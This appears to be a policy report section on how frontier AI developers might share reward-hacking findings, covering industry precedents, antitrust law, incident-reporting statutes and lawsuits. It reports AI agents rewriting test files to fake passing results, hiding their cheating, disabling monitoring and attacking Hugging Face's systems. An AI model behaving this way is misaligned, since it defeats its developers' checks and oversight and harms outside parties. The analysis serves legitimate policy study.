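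Both results could be right. A company that prevents an explosion protects its own plant and staff, so useful advice may be enough to make it act. Emissions mostly harm other people, so a company has less reason to cut them if nobody checks. The same might be true of AI developers. A developer would probably lock its test files after a warning, because doing so improves its own coding model, but it might never measure how often its models cheat in ways that harm only outsiders.

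Responsible Care was mainly a code of conduct, not a way to exchange findings, so it is better evidence about whether companies keep voluntary promises than about what they would share with one another.

### What the Forum has in common with these arrangements

The table compares the arrangements on the features that might explain their results. The Forum's column relies only on its public documents, and its unpublished agreement may contain more.

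| Feature | INPO | Federal indicator system | Responsible Care, first decade | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of members | Regular plant reviews | None | No outside inspection required | None described |
| Sanctions | Peer pressure, with a regulator behind it | None for failing to contribute | No effective penalty | None described |
| Shared losses | High, partly through insurance | Usually low | Moderate, mostly reputation | Unclear, and no shared insurance described |
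| Host | Industry non-profit | Government agency | Trade association | Industry non-profit |
| Competition between members | Low when it began | Varies | High | High |

Every arrangement had a central host, so a host alone can't explain why INPO did better. Of the three earlier arrangements, only INPO had both regular inspection and real sanctions, but it also had the least competition and the greatest shared danger. Three cases are too few to tell which of these mattered most, and the fall in accidents under Responsible Care suggests that some improvements don't need inspection.

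The Forum has a host, and Meserole told Congress that it has a policy against lobbying, which may help members treat its staff as safety specialists rather than advocates. Like INPO, the Forum depends on its industry. INPO's founders first wanted directors from outside the nuclear industry, but they chose a board of industry executives because they feared that operators would not accept outsiders as legitimate. The Forum could therefore still put effective pressure on its members, provided that they let its staff criticise them.

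Copying INPO's rankings would be harder. A power company's chief executive who received a five was embarrassed in front of colleagues but didn't lose customers to them. A developer with the worst reward-hacking rate would reveal it to five competitors, any of which could use it to win contracts if the figure leaked. Expulsion from the Forum would also be a weak sanction unless the shared findings were valuable enough for a company to miss them.

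Inspection seems more practical, because OpenAI already has agreements that let outside evaluators in. The Forum could ask evaluators to check how members handle shared findings as well as what they contribute. At Three Mile Island, an inspector doing this would have measured how long a report from another plant took to reach the control room. At a frontier developer, an evaluator could pick a Forum warning, find out when the engineers who build training environments received it, and check whether they had searched their own graders for the same flaw.

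## What the law allows and requires developers to share

Any industry-body rule requiring rival developers to share findings or act on them would be an agreement between competitors, and so subject to antitrust law. US law probably lets developers exchange most reward-hacking findings, although no existing legal protection clearly covers them. The incident-reporting laws of California, New York and the European Union would rarely require a developer to report a hack that occurred only in training. Writing a finding down and sharing it may increase a developer's legal risk, because a state attorney general can use the record in court.

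### Sharing a flaw and agreeing to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A few kinds, including price-fixing and usually agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification.

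Exchanging information with competitors is not in itself illegal under US antitrust law. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court declined to treat even the exchange of price information as a per se offence. Courts look at how concentrated the market is, whether the information concerns future plans or past events, whether it identifies individual companies, and whether customers can see it too. A confidential channel among six large companies involves a concentrated market and information that customers can't see, so the legal risk depends heavily on what the companies share.

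Sharing a detector or a description of how an agent rewrote an unlocked test file does not reveal prices, customers or release dates to a rival. Environments and transcripts are riskier to share because they can reveal a company's training priorities, and competitors that know one another's plans can more easily avoid competing. The riskiest thing to include in a report would be a release plan, such as "We are holding the model back until March while we fix this."

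Sharing a training fix may be one of the easiest disclosures to defend in court, because it improves rivals' products, which benefits customers. That improvement also makes companies reluctant to share. The main argument against sharing is that members may rely on one another's fixes instead of developing their own.

In 1969, the Justice Department brought a case on a similar theory, accusing the large American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to hold back devices that reduce smog, partly through an arrangement to share patents and research. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. Cooperation on pollution, like cooperation on AI safety, had an obvious public benefit, but the department objected because the companies had allegedly agreed that none would get ahead of the others.

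Agreeing to slow releases carries much more legal risk than exchanging findings. Felstead considers a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, the risk is small, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. If the companies sign a contract, a court might treat it as an agreement to limit output and condemn it per se. If each company contracts separately with the same auditor, the risk is somewhere in between. The features that would make a pause effective, such as verification and penalties for breaking it, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

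Good motives might not protect such an agreement from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out.

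Members of a pool could therefore tell one another that an environment is broken, but each should decide alone whether to stop training or delay a release. A rule requiring every member to stop using a flawed environment until the host approved a repair would come closer to the kind of agreement Felstead warns about.

### What the existing protections cover

Companies that want more certainty can already turn to four kinds of protection.

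In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, issued a joint statement saying that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. They reasoned that such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. That reasoning also fits a description of a reward hack, but the statement concerns threats to computer networks. An agent that breaks out of its test environment looks like such a threat, but one that edits a file it has permission to edit does not. The statement also describes only how the agencies analyse cases, so it doesn't stop a private plaintiff from suing.

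The exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers only sharing for a cybersecurity purpose. The law's definitions centre on unauthorized attempts to harm a computer system or the data in it. An agent that steals another company's credentials would fit these definitions, but an agent that fakes a test result inside its own environment probably would not. The exemption would end if Congress let the law lapse again.

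The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1984 protects joint research. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing an agreement are guaranteed the rule of reason, and a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. The Act's definition of a joint venture includes collecting and exchanging research information. A project to test one developer's fix in another's training would fit this definition well. A standing channel for whatever members find fits less well, but the members could describe it as research into reward hacking and file a notice. The government publishes the participants' names and the venture's general purpose. This would matter little to the Forum, since both are already public. The Forum's May 2026 brief doesn't mention such a notice.

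Finally, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a planned exchange. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. In 2000, the Justice Department gave a favourable letter to the Electric Power Research Institute, which wanted energy companies to share cybersecurity information, and the 2014 statement drew on that letter. A letter could address whether members may give one another training fixes that also improve their products, a question the other protections leave open. But it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and the request normally becomes public.

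The agencies currently have no general guidance on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and opened a joint inquiry into replacing them in 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, notes in its comment that some technology companies and former antitrust enforcers want guidance on collaborations involving AI.

Congress is also considering a protection written for AI, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026. It would allow developers to share information about "covered AI security risks". According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, these include loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Companies would have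 to prove that they qualify and give the Justice Department written notice before any coordinated action, according to a summary from Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets would remain illegal. According to the policy-tracking site PRIA's summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, the bill would also allow limited coordinated delays, which none of the existing protections does.

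Reward hacking would qualify only if it counted as loss of control. That would be easy to argue for an agent that attacked another company's servers to find a solution, but hard to argue for the edited test file, even though the edit could be an early sign of the same habit. The bill would therefore have much the same gap as the Forum's own categories.

The AI antitrust exemption's progress through Congress is unclear. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reported that the bill already included it, citing Bloomberg and one unnamed source.

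### The dispute over a waiver

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress (Amodei, 2026). He acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", although the government would not need to take part in them.

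OpenAI saw less need for an exemption. Sam Altman wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption" before starting work, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and he cited the airline industry as a precedent. OpenAI and Amodei may disagree less than it seems, because Lehane was defending talks about safety, which the rule of reason can probably accommodate, while Amodei also wanted limits on the pace of progress, which carry more legal risk.

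FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He argued that regulation would keep new competitors out while an exemption let the established companies cooperate. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Several antitrust experts thought existing doctrines were enough and pointed to the agencies' earlier position on cybersecurity.

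Ferguson's suspicion has some merit if the pool is closed. If members helped one another fix their graders while smaller developers had to find the same flaws alone, the pool would widen the members' lead. The Forum could reduce the problem by admitting more companies or publishing patterns after a delay.

The lawsuit came six days after Amodei's essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services sued those companies in a federal court in California and want to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to a company slowing down on its own. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint, Buist v. Anthropic, relies on the companies' public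 statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver.

Public support for a rival's essay is weak evidence of an agreement, and the case concerns the pace of development, not the exchange of safety findings. The case still matters to the Forum's members because, if it reaches discovery, when each side must hand over documents, the plaintiffs' lawyers will want to know what the companies told one another in private.

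Most of the antitrust specialists whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance or review letters. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected even to weighing lost competition against safety benefits, because *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it. The Chamber had asked them about slowing or coordinating releases. If most of them thought existing law could handle that, they would presumably worry less about developers sharing a description of a faulty grader.

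The White House Accord commits six companies to meet regularly about safety standards, but it is voluntary and cannot suspend a statute, even with the president's signature. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge and tacit approval of oil companies' conduct gave the companies no immunity. The Accord would make it politically awkward for the Justice Department to sue over the meetings, but it would not protect the companies from suits by consumers or states. In April, before the Accord, the department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said that his team talked every day about the risk of AI companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration," according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*.

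### What developers must report

The duties in the table come from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice that spells out the AI Act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
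|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control, or from theft of or tampering with a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
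| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same as California | 72 hours | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
| EU, AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

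None of these laws would require a report about the coding agent that rewrote its test. Nobody was hurt, and only California's final trigger doesn't depend on actual harm. That trigger requires a deception that also shows a materially greater risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The agent defeated a check, and falsifying a test is arguably a deception, but editing one file in a sealed environment doesn't show a greater risk of catastrophe.

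Two behaviours that OpenAI has disclosed come closer. Models in training wrote themselves instructions to hide their mistakes after cheating. In October, OpenAI also reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The second behaviour looks very much like getting around a developer's monitoring. But the developer is the first to judge whether it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and has a strong incentive to decide that it does not.

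Even the attack on Hugging Face may not be reportable under California's law. It caused no deaths or injuries, and Amodei described the economic damage as minimal. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but the law's final trigger requires deception of the developer and excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. ExploitGym was a test of hacking, so it is debatable whether that exclusion applies. The EU code fits the attack better because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is less clear how the EU's duties apply to unreleased models.

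New York's legislature originally passed a broader law. That version counted a frontier model's autonomous behaviour as an incident if no user had asked for it and it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final version replaced this with wording close to California's.

Under the EU code, regulators can also learn about reward hacking when there has been no incident. Companies that have signed the code must assess a model's tendencies, including misalignment with human intent, and report their risk assessment to the AI Office. A developer could describe its model's reward hacking in this assessment, but its competitors would not see the report.

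### Proposals to widen reporting

On 18 November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations from a group of experts on AI safety. According to Random Lengths News, the recommendations would expand incident reporting, let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. The announcement gives no new threshold for a reportable incident. The testing requirement could matter more for reward hacking than the reporting one, because an outside tester present during training could see the cheating even if it didn't meet a reporting threshold.

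Federal proposals differ on whether developers must report safety incidents. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require developers of frontier models to report them and submit to independent review. It would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). An earlier draft of the Act set penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Senator Mark Warner has instead proposed a voluntary reporting system (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A voluntary system could accept the minor cases that a mandatory one would exclude, if companies trusted whoever received the reports.

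Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the proposal that comes closest to covering reward hacking. At an online meeting of leaders on 28 October, he suggested that interested countries and other parties start a small pilot for reporting AI incidents. They would first agree on common categories and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. Wong modelled the idea on the aviation industry, which studies near misses as well as accidents. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* quotes him as saying that such cases "may not trigger existing reporting requirements" but can still offer lessons.

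Wong also noted that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although the governments and businesses that use the models see failures too. A customer whose coding agent faked its tests could report that without any developer's consent. But customers can't see the training in which the developer first rewarded the habit, so the pilot would collect many reports of failures and little information about their causes. Its success would also depend on protecting the people who report, which took the most negotiation in aviation's system. Wong's outline, as The Straits Times reports it, doesn't cover immunity or penalties.

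### When a shared finding becomes evidence

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke a state law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he challenges. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

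Reward hacking is part of the case. The Associated Press quotes Bonta as writing that OpenAI's models "cheat on tasks" and try to deceive monitors about their misbehaviour. He argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, so any record that staff knew about the cheating could help him. Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI's publications, including its October disclosure about disabled monitoring and a later research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. His office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

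Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications about selected incidents, according to a passage of the complaint that The Vanguard USA takes from the news site CyberScoop. A warning sent to competitors through the Forum would be another external communication of this kind. The Forum could promise its members confidentiality, but that wouldn't normally defeat a subpoena, and a message to a competitor would rarely count as privileged legal advice.

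Alabama has gone further by seeking the names of OpenAI employees who raised safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The state's August 2026 subpoena defines the incident partly by citing reports that OpenAI and Hugging Face had published (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). Investigators have good reason to want to interview employees who raised concerns. But an engineer who expects to be named may hesitate to report a hack internally, and developers can't pool findings that were never reported.

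The Forum argues that taking part in information sharing should not trigger a duty to report to the government, because companies would respond by sharing less. Under California's law, sharing alone wouldn't trigger that duty, which depends on what happened. But a shared report could prove when the developer discovered an incident, and therefore when the 15-day reporting period began. A company that searches its own records after reading a rival's warning and finds a serious incident also has its own deadline to meet, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that it not search.

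The objection to the Forum's position is that a closed channel could leave regulators unaware of a danger that six companies know well. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer in the class action, made a related complaint about "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies, though he was talking about slowing development. The risk is greatest for cases just below the reporting threshold. If five developers each judged that their agents' tampering with monitors did not create a materially greater catastrophic risk, the Forum might be the only body that knew about all five cases.

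Supporters of the Schiff and Banks bill argue the opposite. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI says in a press release from Sen. Adam Schiff's office (2026) that companies with legal cover for sharing "lose the excuse for staying silent". That is true of antitrust risk, but the bill's published summaries don't describe any protection from a suit like Bonta's. PRIA's summary mentions limits on the public disclosure of what companies submit, but those limits would not necessarily stop an attorney general from demanding the same documents directly from the company.

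Lawmakers could borrow from aviation to protect both voluntary sharing and enforcement. The Forum might send regulators a regular summary of reported patterns, with counts but no company names, while companies would still have to report serious incidents as they do now. A statute could then bar regulators from using a voluntary report against the company that filed it, but leave them free to act on anything they learned in other ways. California already has part of this arrangement, since SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests and provides for anonymised annual summaries. A federal protection would have to bind the states too, or a state could still use a voluntary report as evidence against the company.

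Such protection would make it harder to build cases against developers. If it had covered the reports in which OpenAI described its models' misbehaviour, Bonta would have had to build much more of his case from Hugging Face's records, outside researchers and former employees.
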